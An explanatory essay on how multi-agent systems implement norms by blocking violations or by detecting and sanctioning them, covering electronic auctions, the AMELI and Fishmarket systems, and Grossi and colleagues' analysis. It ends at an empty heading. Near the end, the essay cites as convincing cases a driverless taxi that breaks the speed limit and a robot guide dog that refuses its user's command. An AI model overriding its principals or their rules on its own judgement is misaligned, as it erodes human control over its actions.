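# Making autonomous software agents keep to norms: blocking violations, or detecting and sanctioning them

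## Norms, autonomous agents and the two ways of enforcing a norm

A normative multi-agent system is a computer system in which several independent programs, called agents, interact under explicitly stated rules, called norms. Typical settings are electronic markets and automated negotiation, where agents belonging to different owners deal with one another on a shared platform. The platform's operator wants all the agents to follow certain norms but cannot control how they work internally.

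Such an operator can enforce a norm in two basic ways. It can build the system so that a forbidden action is impossible, or it can leave the action possible, watch for it and penalise whoever takes it. Railways use both. A ticket barrier stays shut until the passenger presents a valid ticket. On a line without barriers, anyone can board, and an inspector checks some passengers and fines those who have not paid.

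### Agents, owners and open systems

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes agents as autonomous entities that make independent decisions and act to achieve their goals. A purchasing program fits this description if it receives a budget and a list of parts and then picks the suppliers and prices itself, but not if it only forwards the orders its owner types. An agent is autonomous in this sense when it makes the decisions itself, which requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence.

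Most such agents act for a person or firm, which Noriega, Chopra and colleagues call the principal in *Regulated MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent system). They hold that the rules ultimately bind the principal, much as a business owner answers for a government filing that an accountant prepared. Fining a piece of software can therefore make sense, because the principal's money is at stake.

A multi-agent system is open when agents built by different parties can enter it and the operator can neither inspect nor change their internals. In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot add that the parties have competing interests, and that their agents may break the rules by accident or on purpose. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give electronic markets, dispute resolution and negotiation protocols as examples. Agents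 may also come and go as they please, so an agent that is fined may leave without paying.

If one developer writes all the agents, making them follow the rules is ordinary programming. Yan and colleagues review several agent designs of this kind. In NoA, a filter inside the agent discards every action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. In NBDI, the agent selects only desires that comply with its norms. Neither design helps the operator of an open market, who sees only the bids, offers and payments that a stranger's program sends. The operator cannot check whether the program contains such a mechanism and cannot install one. The operator can refuse a message, record it, or attach consequences to it, but all of these act on outward behaviour. Operators of language-model agents can at least write rules into the model's instructions, but *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of such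 agents in simulated markets, argues that these instructions do not bind agents the way institutions do.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, addressed to the agent and stated separately from its program. The railway's ticket rule, for example, is written in the conditions of carriage, regardless of what a passenger intends.

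Researchers usually sort norms into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. On the railway, for example, passengers must hold a ticket, must not smoke, and may bring a bicycle. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, gives tipping in a restaurant as an example of an obligation and littering in a park as an example of a prohibited act. Breaking an obligation or a prohibition can lead to a sanction. Permissions usually carry no sanction, since nobody breaks a permission by not using it.

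Obligation and prohibition are two descriptions of the same thing. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, gives the standard equivalence:

obligatory A = not permitted not-A = forbidden not-A

An obligation can be restated as a prohibition, so "passengers must hold a ticket" amounts to "passengers must not travel without one". Permission has a use where several authorities issue norms. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, retell a game devised by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. A king permits hunting on Saturdays. His minister, who may issue commands but may not alter the king's, then prohibits hunting all week. The ban has no effect on Saturdays, but only because the king explicitly permitted hunting then.

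The practice of describing software and law in the same terms goes back largely to the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot. In 1993 they proposed to regard law, computer systems and many other organisations as "normative systems". In a passage quoted by Logrippo, they define a normative system as any set of interacting agents "whose behaviour can usefully be regarded as governed by norms". Noriega and colleagues credit them with being the first in this technical setting to distinguish between making a violation impossible and leaving the agent able to commit it.

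Their companion paper, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (Jones and Sergot, 1995; earlier version 1992), examines what deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, contributes to specifying a computer system. Their worked example is the library regulations at Imperial College. They conclude that designers need some form of deontic logic whenever a specification must distinguish the ideal state of affairs from the actual one.

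A designer can also use this argument to decide when to leave norms out. If a barrier really admits nobody without a ticket, the station's software does not need the category "passenger who ought to have a ticket and has none", because no such passenger reaches the platform. Library borrowers, however, do keep books too long, so a library's software has to represent overdue loans, and somebody has to decide what follows. Noriega and colleagues go further, saying that a constraint no agent could violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm.

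### The barrier and the inspector

In this field, regimentation means implementing a norm by making violations impossible within the system, as a barrier does. Enforcement means leaving violations possible, but detecting them and reacting to them, as an inspector does. Some researchers use other terms for the same division. Noriega and colleagues call the second method "regulation", and Yan and colleagues call the two methods "regimented" and "regulated" enforcement.

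Grossi and colleagues make it exact. They write a norm as a formula of the form

pre → [a] viol

which means that whenever the condition *pre* holds, taking action *a* leads to a state that the designer has marked as a violation. For the railway, *pre* is "has no ticket" and *a* is "board". Now picture everything that can happen as a tree, in which each node is a state of the system and each branch an action. Regimentation cuts off the branches that lead from *pre* to a violation. Enforcement, in its simplest form, leaves every branch in place and changes the payoffs at the tips. In their running example, a robot arm must not move a whole stack of blocks at once. At the outset the forbidden move is worth 1 to the arm and the permitted move 0. After enforcement the values are the other way round. The arm can still make the forbidden move, but it would be irrational to do so.

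A designer cannot always choose to regiment a norm. Grossi and colleagues give the duty to return library books on time as a norm that nobody can regiment. Blocking a person's actions does not make them bring a book back. Noriega and colleagues separate the norms that can be regimented from those that cannot by where the action takes place. A bank's software holds the account balance, so the bank can make sure that the account is never overdrawn. The customer's chequebook is outside the software, so the bank can only forbid the customer to write a cheque for more than the account contains. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) states that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible.

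A device that Grossi and colleagues call a retarded precondition falls between blocking violations and sanctioning them. The system lets an action run and undoes it if the result is forbidden. If a norm forbids throwing a six, for example, strict regimentation would have to ban throwing the die altogether, whereas this device allows the throw and takes it back if a six comes up. It suits databases, where changes are easy to undo, much better than trains, whose departures cannot be undone.

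Where both methods are feasible, the argument for regimentation is that it is predictable. Agents make mistakes, and a barrier stops careless passengers as well as dishonest ones. The argument against it, as Grossi and colleagues present it, is that the people who write the rules also make mistakes and cannot foresee every circumstance. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Some researchers go further and argue that certain violations are useful to the system itself.

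Enforcement needs a sanction, which is a consequence attached to a detected violation, such as a warning, a fine, suspension or removal (Yan and colleagues also count rewards for compliance). Sanctions often come in layers. In *Governing Governance*, a passenger without a ticket owes a fine, and a guard who finds that the passenger refuses to pay should put them off the train.

Yan and colleagues show how a designer can write such layers in a programming language for norms. In their example, an agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task. If alice fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine. If bob does not, the program creates a sanction that removes bob from the system. The emergency clause allows an exception that a simple ticket barrier does not.

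### When a fine deters

Grossi and colleagues' swap of payoffs takes for granted that every violation meets its penalty. Inspectors do not check everybody, so the size of the fine is only half of the matter. Yan and colleagues describe a line of work by Fagundes and co-authors in which agents choose between conforming and violating by expected utility, weighing the cost of a violation against the probability of detection. For a simple fine this gives the deterrence condition:

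p × F ≥ G

Here *p* is the probability that the system detects a violation and imposes the fine, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the agent gains from the violation.

In an example with invented figures, breaking a rule gains an agent 100 and the fine is 400. The condition requires *p* to be at least 100/400, or 25%. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is 80, so breaking the rule still nets the agent 20 on average. At 30%, the expected fine is 120 and the agent loses 20 on average. At exactly 25%, the expected fine equals the gain.

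The calculation rests on assumptions that an open system can easily upset. It takes the agent to be self-interested, in the narrow sense that it compares average gains and losses and cares about nothing else. A faulty program compares nothing, and a fine can only give its owner a reason to repair it. The agent must also know the odds. If it believes that inspectors catch one violator in ten, it will break the rule even when they catch one in three. And it must be unable to avoid paying. If half of all fined agents disappear and come back under new names, the expected cost of being caught falls to 200, and detection has to reach 50%. (The figures also let the agent keep its 100 when caught. If the system takes that back on top of the fine, 20% is enough.)

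A larger fine lowers the detection rate that the operator needs, but Grossi and colleagues warn against sanctions that are too high as well as too low, because once an agent has incurred the maximum, no further penalty remains to deter it from more violations.

### Questions to ask of any such system

An operator also has to settle questions that the arithmetic doesn't cover, and many of them apply to barriers as well as inspectors.

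- What does the mechanism prevent? A barrier guarantees that nobody passes that gate without a ticket. It has no bearing on the low fence further down the platform, or on smoking aboard. Software that passes on only permitted messages has the same limit, since its guarantee covers the messages and nothing that the agents do elsewhere.

- What must somebody observe? The barrier has to recognise a valid ticket before the passenger moves. The inspector can look later, but must then connect the violation with a particular person. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* sorts proposals by who does the observing, which may be the agents taking part in an interaction, other agents looking on, or an institution.

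- Who pays? In a large system a separate monitoring component can be a significant overhead, as *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) points out. Handing the work to the agents moves the cost to them and creates a new difficulty, because an inspector may neglect the job. Grossi and colleagues show that enforcers need norms of their own, which in turn need implementing, and so on upwards. The series stops only at a level where the system regiments or automatically enforces all the norms.

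- Which errors occur? A missed violation lowers *p*. A false positive, meaning a compliant agent treated as a violator, does harm of a less obvious kind. If compliant agents pay the fine with probability *q*, then complying has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F ≥ G. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 5% raises the required detection rate from 25% to 30%. This gives a precise sense to Grossi and colleagues' remark that norms lose their force to motivate when the system sanctions without reason.

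- What happens when the rule is wrong? A barrier with a faulty rule turns away every passenger whom the fault affects until somebody reprograms it. An inspector can waive the fine, though a passenger with a good excuse then depends on the inspector's judgement. Enforcement also leaves a trace that designers can use. Grossi and colleagues suggest that frequent violation of a norm is a sign that it does not work as intended, and that the system could then ask the agents to vote on changing it. Under regimentation there are no violations to count, so an operator who wants the same warning has to keep a record of the attempts that the system refused.

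## Electronic auctions that pass on only permitted messages

Participants in an electronic auction act only by sending messages, whether to register, bid or pay, so software that carries all the messages can block the forbidden ones. From the 1990s onwards, Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, Marc Esteva and others at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), near Barcelona, built auctions that work this way, and later general tools for building similar systems. They call such a system an electronic institution, meaning software that defines the roles, interactions and norms of an open multi-agent system and applies them while the system runs.

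### The fish market at Blanes

The group used the fish market in Blanes, a port in Catalonia, as its model. Noriega describes how it works in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. Auction house staff label each box of fish with its weight, variety and quality, and offer the boxes in the order the boats came into port. For each box, the auctioneer starts at a high price and rapidly calls lower ones until a buyer says "mine". Economists call this a Dutch auction. Buyers pay the house before they take the fish, and the house pays the fishermen.

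In his doctoral thesis, *Agent Mediated Auctions*, Noriega (1997) redesigned this market so that software agents could trade in it alongside people. In his version, all interaction goes through the computer as messages, and only what passes through the computer can bind anyone. A nod or a shout has no effect, so a trader who wants to buy has to send a message that the software can inspect before it takes effect.

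In the group's early Java versions, every trader could deal with the market only through a program called a remote control. According to Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues, in *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, a buyer's agent could send its remote control just three kinds of message: a request for admission with a login and password, a bid, and an exit. It could receive sixteen kinds, including price calls, sales and fines. Owners could write their agents in any programming language that could start the remote control and exchange text with it.

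### Rules written as a graph

The later tools separate the rules of a market from the software that applies them. A designer writes the rules in three parts.

The first is the dialogical framework, which fixes who can talk and in what terms. It contains a vocabulary (box, price, credit), a language for the content of messages, and a list of the kinds of speech act that participants may perform, such as declaring, requesting or promising. It also lists the roles. Internal roles, such as auctioneer, belong to the institution's own staff, and external roles, such as buyer and seller, are open to outsiders. Every message then has the form

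ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t)

where *ι* is the kind of speech act, *φ* the content and *t* the time.

The second part is a set of scenes. A scene is one activity with its own protocol, such as the bidding, and the designer draws it as a graph. The nodes are the states that the conversation can be in. Each edge carries either a pattern that a message must match or a timeout. A simplified bidding scene for the fish market looks like this:

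| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | The auctioneer offers a box at a price | Price called |
| Price called | A buyer bids | Price called |
| Price called | Time runs out | Bids closed |
| Bids closed | The auctioneer calls a new price | Price called |
| Bids closed | The auctioneer announces a sale or withdraws the box | Ready |

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, give the full definition as a tuple:

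s = ⟨R, CL, W, w₀, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩

*R* is the set of roles and *CL* the language of the scene. *W* is the set of states, with *w₀* the initial state and *W_f* the final ones. An agent in role *r* may enter the scene in the states *WA_r* and leave it in the states *WE_r*. *Θ* is the set of edges, and *λ* labels them. The last two items set the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role. An edge can also carry constraints that refer to earlier messages, for example that a buyer may accept only the lowest offer made in the round.

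The third part, the performative structure, links the scenes. In the Blanes specification, a buyer goes from the entrance to an admission scene, then to the auction room, and then to a settlement scene or the exit. Transitions between scenes control who moves on and when. Some let an agent choose among several scenes, while others hold agents until a whole group can proceed together. An agent's role may also change between scenes. In a second market that Esteva and colleagues use as an example, traders first meet in one room according to the goods they want, and become buyers or sellers only when they enter a trading room.

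Designers draw all this in ISLANDER, a graphical editor that also checks the specification for errors and saves it as an XML file. AMELI, the program that runs the institution, applies the rules in that file, so the same copy of AMELI can run a fish auction or a procurement procedure. Changing the rules means loading a new file. The group also built a simulator for trying out a specification, a generator of skeleton agents that can follow it, and a monitor that displays events as they happen.

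### One bid on its way through AMELI

AMELI is a group of software agents. An institution manager admits outside agents as participants and starts new scenes. Each running scene has a scene manager, and each transition has a transition manager. Each participant communicates with the managers and other participants only through its own governor, an agent that belongs to the institution.

Suppose AMELI is running the bidding scene above and the auctioneer has just called 4,000 pesetas for a box of prawns. A buyer's agent wants the box.

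1. The agent sends its governor a request to make the bid. The governor replies that the request is in order, that it is incorrect, or that it cannot interpret it.
2. The governor forwards a correct request to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager looks at the edges that leave the current state. It checks whether the bid matches the pattern on one of them, including the sender's role, and whether any constraints on that edge hold.
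4. If so, the scene manager updates the record of the scene and sends the bid to the governors of the agents it is addressed to, which deliver it. The buyer's governor reports success.
5. If not, the scene manager sends the bid to nobody. The buyer's governor reports a failure and the reason for it.

A bid that arrives after time runs out fails at step 3, because no edge for a buyer's bid leaves the state "Bids closed". A bid from a seller's agent trying to push up the price of its own fish also fails at this step, because the edge accepts bids only from buyers. Esteva and colleagues show a refusal from a test run, in which a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. A constraint in the specification prohibited this, so the scene manager rejected the message, and BIGWire's governor notified it of the failure.

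Later descriptions move the check from the scene manager to the governor. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues write in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that governors forward only messages that match an outgoing edge, and Noriega describes each governor as a local version of the whole institution. Other participants see no difference, but the load shifts. If a faulty agent sends a thousand late bids, only its own governor has to check them, whereas in the 2004 design the scene manager shared by all participants has to do so.

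Mediation adds messages even when every agent follows the norms. With eleven buyers in the room, one price call takes 24 messages: one from the auctioneer to its governor, one to the scene manager, eleven to the buyers' governors and eleven to the buyers. Direct communication would need 11. Esteva and colleagues expect AMELI to cope with large numbers of agents because its parts can run on different machines, but they report no measurements.

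### What holds whatever the agents are like

Every scene starts in a state that the designer chose. A message that matches an edge moves the scene to another state in the graph, and a message that matches no edge leaves the state unchanged. So the scene never leaves the graph, however many messages the agents send, and no participant receives a message that the rules did not allow at that moment.

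This argument does not depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. Noriega's *Fencing the Open Fields*, a paper about real applications, describes a market that neither requires ability, truthfulness or goodwill of a buyer's agent nor tests for them. The agent may be clever, faulty or malicious, but it can only choose among the messages that the rules permit and fill in their contents. Noriega calls breaking the rules inside the institution "impossible". The other agents benefit too, because their programmers need not write code to handle sellers who bid or bids on boxes that nobody has offered.

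The guarantee holds only if the institution's governor software works correctly and the designer has drawn the right graph. It also does not ensure a good market. In the group's first tournament for trading agents, held with final-year students at the Technical University of Catalonia, all the agents kept to the protocol. But the starting prices, credit and scoring rule favoured agents that bought as much as possible as early as possible, and the short pauses between price calls worked against agents that took time to deliberate.

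### A filter without a centre

Naftaly Minsky and his colleagues at Rutgers University in New Jersey developed a similar filter, law-governed interaction, for distributed systems in general. Like the Barcelona group, Minsky and Ungureanu start in *Law-Governed Interaction* from the difficulty that different organisations build and manage parts of the same software with little knowledge of one another. Each agent communicates through a controller, and all the controllers in a community apply the same explicit rules, called the law, to the messages their agents send and receive. Minsky (2014) points out in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* that this kind of control takes no account of the components' code.

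A controller resembles a governor in these respects, but it works without a scene manager. It decides by itself, from the law, the message and its own record of what its agent has done. Minsky (2007), in *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems*, claims that the model therefore scales well even for many "stateful" policies, in which the decision on a message depends on earlier ones. The Moses software implements this model.

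A credit limit suits this arrangement. A buyer's controller can start with a balance of 50,000 pesetas, subtract each purchase, and block any bid above what remains, without information from any other component. Ties are harder to handle because each of the equal bids is permissible on its own, and neither buyer's controller can see the other bid. Some component has to receive both bids and resolve the tie. The auctioneer's controller could do it, but it would then be a central component for that decision, much like AMELI's scene manager.

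Distributing the decisions also changes what the participants must trust. In AMELI they trust one operator, who runs all the governors and managers. Under law-governed interaction a seller must trust that the controller beside every buyer applies the common law and that nobody has tampered with it. A buyer who could rewrite the controller could evade the law. The controllers therefore need hosts that all sides trust, or a way to prove to one another which law they apply.

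### A fine in the original rules

The first Fishmarket systems combined blocking with punishment. Under the rules that Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues set out, if a buyer bids more than it can pay, the auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price and the buyer owes a fine. The market expels a buyer that does not pay the fine.

Under the algorithm, if a single buyer bids at price *p* and has at least *p* in credit, the market sells it the box and deducts *p*. If its credit is too low, the market fines it a fixed fraction of *p*. In the student tournament, this fraction was 0.25 and the bidding restarted at 1.25 × *p*. For example, a buyer with 3,000 pesetas left that bids at 4,000 pays a fine of 1,000 and keeps 2,000, and the bidding restarts at 5,000. A buyer with 800 pesetas left that makes the same bid cannot pay the fine, so the market removes it from the auction.

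The design thus treated two closely related norms differently. The market regiments the norm against acquiring fish without the money by never completing such a sale, but it only enforces the ban on bidding without the money. The designers could have regimented the ban as well, since the market held every buyer's balance and could have refused the bid. In his later account of the traditional auction house, Noriega mentions that it confirms a buyer's credit before allowing a bid.

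Under these rules, an unfunded bid harms the other buyers by delaying the auction. In the tournament the price fell by 10 pesetas every second, so after a restart at 5,000 they had to wait 100 seconds for it to return to 4,000. An agent might send such a bid on purpose, to keep a rival from buying at a slightly lower price. Detection is certain, so *p*, the probability of detection in the deterrence condition, equals 1 and the fine only has to match the gain. The penalties do little to deter an agent that has spent nearly all its credit, because it can't pay the fine and has little use for its place in the auction. Expulsion at least prevents it from repeating the violation in that auction.

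### Why a filter cannot make anybody pay

Blocking cannot make a buyer pay, just as it cannot make a borrower return a library book, because a filter can only select from the messages that agents send. If a buyer who owes money sends nothing, the filter has no payment to pass on.

Restating the obligation as a prohibition on failing to pay does not help, because an agent that fails to pay sends no message for the software to intercept.

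AMELI accordingly treats obligations differently from bids. The designer writes a norm as a rule which, in its simplest form, reads

done(s₁, γ₁) ∧ ¬done(s₂, γ₂) → obl

If somebody has sent message *γ₁* in scene *s₁*, and nobody has yet sent *γ₂* in scene *s₂*, then the obligation *obl* holds. For example, once a buyer has accepted an offer in the trading room, it has an obligation to pay, which lasts until it does. The governor splits the norm into one rule that adds the obligation to the agent's list and another that removes it after the payment, and notifies the agent each time. Esteva and colleagues provide no operation for when the payment never comes, so the obligation stays on the list.

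Designers can reduce the problem of agents that fail to act by withholding something the agent wants until it does. In Noriega's account of electronic institutions, a buyer may leave the auction house only after paying all its dues. This gives the buyer a motive to pay, but a buyer that stays in the settlement scene indefinitely still leaves the seller unpaid. A timeout also helps where silence has a harmless meaning. When nobody bids, the auctioneer calls the next price, so a crashed agent does not hold up the auction.

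The most effective way to enforce an obligation is for the institution to perform the action itself. In the Fishmarket, when a buyer wins a box, the market's software deducts the price from credit that the buyer set up earlier, so the buyer does not have to send a payment. This works only for actions that the institution controls, such as moving money between accounts it keeps, and not for physically delivering the goods.

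### Into real fish markets

The group took the design to working ports with MASFIT, a system meant to let buyers take part in several fish markets at once through software agents (Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, *MASFIT*, 2004). It worked with the fish markets of three ports, the fisheries office of the Catalan government, and AUTEC, a firm that supplied the markets with bidding clocks and accounting systems. Buyers in the hall bid as before, but they now also competed with remote buyers. A remote buyer could send any number of agents, and the market owned each agent's governor.

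It is not entirely clear whether MASFIT went beyond user trials. Noriega's *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006) describes a working system in trials with users, with commercial deployment still waiting on AUTEC's business requirements, but his *Regulating Virtual Interactions* calls it a production system. The 2006 paper doesn't give the number of trades or agents. The figures the group did publish come from small experiments. The student tournament had eleven buyers' agents and 21 auctions, and the market shown in the AMELI paper had five agents in its completed trading session. The auction software also circulated as a research tool, and by October 1998 IIIA-CSIC was offering a test version for download.

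MASFIT shows that a filter also needs ordinary legal guarantees and sanctions to cover what the governors cannot. The auction house must pay the seller for every box sold, whether or not the buyer pays. It protects itself with a contract, signed before the buyer's first bid, that sets up a line of credit or money held in escrow. AUTEC accepts penalties if its system breaks down.

Much of the trade also happens outside the messages that governors check. Before MASFIT, a buyer who wanted to bid in two ports at once stationed a partner in the second hall and kept in touch by telephone. Remote buyers can still telephone one another, and could agree not to compete for the same boxes while sending only valid messages, or none. Fishermen could sell their catch privately on the quay, and Noriega counts the duty to bring it to the auction house among the conventions that usually depend on contracts.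 His thesis also considers a buyer who conspires with the auction house's staff, a risk he would leave to supervision, insurance and the law.

### Moves that the designer did not foresee

A filter blocks any message the specification leaves out, even a reasonable one. For example, if a buyer's agent bids by mistake in AMELI, it can cancel the message before the software processes it. After that, the buyer can withdraw the bid only if the designer included withdrawals in the specification. A human auctioneer could excuse the mistake without such a rule.

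Designers can also permit too much, so that an auction never ends even though every message is valid. For example, two software agents with the same strategy may bid the same price each time the auctioneer restarts the round. The Fishmarket rules deal with this by counting these collisions. In the tournament, after three in a row, the market picked one of the bidders at random.

While Noriega was studying the auction house in Blanes, it replaced shouted bids with an electronic system whose fixed rules took over some decisions that staff had previously made case by case. He thought the change probably made the market fairer and more reliable but somewhat less flexible, and he argued against automating the remaining decisions for its own sake. For instance, letting the auctioneer choose how long to pause between lots probably harmed nobody.

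AMELI's monitor displays rejected messages as well as accepted ones, so the operator has a record of refused attempts that may indicate a faulty rule. Fixing the rule requires a new specification, however, because participants cannot change the rules while the institution is running.

For an auction this may be acceptable, because the same few moves recur all day and a lot of money depends on them. Noriega doubts that it would suit hospital protocols, where doctors must be free to deal with unusual cases. Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online procurement system, takes a different approach. A purchase there takes one to three months, and the law leaves participants room for interpretation at many stages. Noriega explains that the system fixes only the basic steps and their deadlines, and otherwise relies on publicity, the opposed interests of buyers and suppliers, and a central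 authority that can impose substantial penalties.

Some of the Barcelona researchers came to share the objection. In a paper with colleagues at Utrecht University (Aldewereld et al.), they write that such constraints severely limit the agents' autonomy, and they propose to let some violations happen and have AMELI detect them.

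## A chess match with and without a referee

The Utrecht group also made a general argument for letting some violations happen. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Latin for "where there is law, there is sanction"), a 2006 workshop paper published in 2007, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum ask when an institution should block violations and when it should react to them. They argue from a thought experiment about chess and a short formula, without a running system or an experiment. A later paper, *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, calls their work a high-level analysis.

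### One set of rules, three games

Suppose first that two software agents play through a program that accepts only legal moves, so neither can move a rook diagonally. The program regiments all the rules of chess. Grossi and colleagues put AMELI's governors in the same class, and find such systems safe and clear but hard to change.

In this version, the board accepts any move, and an automatic referee notices every illegal one and always reacts. Players can now make an illegal move on purpose, for example to distract the opponent or to signal something. The paper calls a reaction this certain a perfect deterrent, but it does not deter every violation. With *p* equal to 1 in the deterrence condition, a player still breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is a minute off the player's clock and the distraction is worth two minutes, the player will make the illegal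 move.

At a live tournament, the referee may overlook an illegal move, or see it and do nothing. A contest committee then has to annul the game, but it may fail to do so. Because cheating can succeed, players have a reason to care whether they can trust each other. A player who keeps to the rules earns some trust from the opponent, which is impossible on a board that accepts only legal moves.

The pieces move by the same rules in all three games, but the games differ in which actions the players have, the consequences of those actions, and what one player can learn about the other. An operator who has settled the rules of chess must therefore still choose which of these games the agents will play.

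### Norms for the enforcers

An institution that reacts to violations needs somebody to look for them and somebody to respond, and it usually tells them to do so by means of further norms. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on the data-protection policies of Spain's National Transplant Organization:

- A substantive norm describes the behaviour that the institution wants. The organization may not use racial data when it allocates organs to patients.
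- A check norm tells somebody to look for violations. An inspecting authority should carry out random checks every two months.
- A reaction norm lays down the response. If an allocation did use racial data, the hospital must pay a fine.

The example leaves open who has to impose the fine. This matters in practice because nobody can be blamed for ignoring a reaction norm that binds nobody in particular.

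An institution can detect violations through random checks or by watching all the time, as a referee does at a sports match. It can also let agents report violations and then verify their claims, which the authors consider more complicated because it requires something like a tribunal. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies this kind of reporting among competing language-model agents. A reported agent can lose all its later rewards, so its rivals have a motive to abuse the procedure.

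### Where the series of enforcers ends

Because inspectors can neglect their duties, an institution can add a second level of enforcement, with check and reaction norms for the inspectors, then a third, and so on. According to Grossi and colleagues, the institution can end the series by either regimenting the norms of the last level or leaving violations of them unpunished. Their example of the second option is a supreme court, whose rulings are final even if they violate a norm.

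Where the series ends affects which violations agents can commit without being sanctioned. For example, a country might automatically sanction any police officer who detects a speeding driver and issues no fine, but do nothing about officers who fail to check. Drivers there could not rely on a friendly officer to let them off, but they could still speed without being fined on any road without a patrol. The paper acknowledges that such a country is unrealistic.

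The paper also states that an institution sanctions every violation if it regiments the check and reaction norms of the first level. This is true of a chess referee whose check norm is "examine every move", but not of the transplant example. There, an inspector who never misses a two-monthly random check obeys the norm perfectly and still sees only a sample of the allocations. An obedient enforcer therefore brings *p* up to 1 only if the check norm covers every case and the enforcer can observe what it needs to.

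### The formula

Grossi and colleagues summarise the process in one line. Let *S* be the set of norms that a designer wants to implement. Regiment(X) stands for those norms in a set *X* that the system regiments. Enforce(X) stands for *X* together with all the norms that specify how to enforce it. Then

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

The backslash means "without". The designer sets aside the norms that the system regiments, keeps the rest, and adds the check and reaction norms that the rest require.

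Take an invented online tournament with three norms. Players must move the pieces only as the rules allow (*m*), must not move out of turn (*t*), and must not take advice from another program during the game (*a*). The tournament's software carries every move, so it can regiment *m* and *t*. It cannot regiment *a*, because the advice reaches the player by some other route. This gives

S = {m, t, a}

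Regiment(S) = {m, t}

S \ Regiment(S) = {a}

Implement(S) = Enforce({a}) = {a, c, r}

Here *c* is a check norm that tells the referee to compare each player's moves with those of a strong chess program, and *r* is a reaction norm that tells the referee to award the game to the opponent of a player who took advice. The designer still has three norms, but two of them are new and bind the referee. If the software could also regiment *a*, there would be nothing left to enforce and the result would be the empty set. The paper therefore concludes that a designer can get rid of norms only through regimentation.

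When norms remain, the designer must apply the formula again to the result. Suppose the referee is a person who may neglect both duties, and every norm needs one check norm and one reaction norm. The set then grows to seven norms in the second round and fifteen in the third. If the designer instead builds *c* and *r* into the software, the next round removes them as regimented, keeps *a*, and adds *c* and *r* back to enforce it. The result is again {a, c, r}, so the set stops growing, but it never becomes empty because players can still take advice.

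The formula shows which norms somebody still has to enforce, but not how well they are enforced. A referee who carries out *c* faithfully may still mistake a strong, honest player for a cheat.

### The parcel that nobody may hand over unopened

Grossi and colleagues give two reasons why a designer might not want to regiment everything the software can reach, even if regimentation removes the need for all these extra norms. The first is that regimentation can make ordinary activities too cumbersome.

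A postal service, for example, may want no damaged parcel to count as delivered. It could require the deliverer to wait until the addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed that the contents are in order. This would work, but every delivery would take longer and the addressee would always have to be at home. An electronic institution is supposed to increase trust between agents and make their dealings easier, but this requirement would increase trust by making dealings harder.

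Whether the trade is worth making depends on how common and how serious the violations are. Suppose opening a parcel takes five minutes and one parcel in 200 arrives damaged. Deliverers then wait an average of 1,000 minutes for each damaged parcel they find, and a complaints procedure saves time if it takes less than that per case. The comparison changes if nobody can make good the damage afterwards or establish whether the deliverer or the addressee broke the vase. Some barriers add almost no work. An online shop that ships goods only after the customer has agreed to the card payment, another of the paper's examples, adds one click to the purchase.

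### Which violations are useful?

The other reason is that violations can be useful to a society as a whole, an argument Grossi and colleagues credit to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi.

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a true norm presupposes the possibility of intentional violation, so designers should not hardwire obligations. In his view, complying with a norm requires both the right behaviour and respect for the authority behind the norm as the motive. For example, a passenger who leaves his bus seat because he has reached his stop has not acknowledged a pregnant woman's right to it. Noriega and colleagues hold a similar view, and Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a set of course slides, makes violability part of the definition. But this view concerns what deserves the name "norm",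 so an operator who only wants legal chess moves can accept it and still block illegal ones. The practical case for tolerating violations therefore has to rest on their effects.

The chess example only weakly supports this. A player who distracts the opponent with an illegal move gains at the opponent's expense, and it is hard to see how the tournament benefits. The other suggestion is better. Players could build up a reputation for keeping to the rules, and a tournament could admit only those with a good one. This benefit depends on players having been able to break the rules, and it is worth having mainly when they will later meet in places where violations are not blocked.

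More convincing cases come from outside the paper. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. It also describes a robot guide dog that refuses a blind user's command to go forward at a green light because a car is running the red.

Human organisations also seem to depend on some rule-breaking. Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek observe in *How Institutions Decay* that civil servants sometimes "work to rule" at the expense of public services. *Fighting corruption with transparent organizations* warns that efforts to stamp out corruption can have the same result by suppressing "functional deviance". Catino (2026) studied railway workers who broke safety regulations meant to protect them, and traced the violations to a gap between the formal rules and what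 the job required. A violation that keeps the work going may also put the worker in danger. Catino recommends dealing first with the formal arrangements that produce the violations, which supports better rules more than tolerance.

### Could a written exception do the same work?

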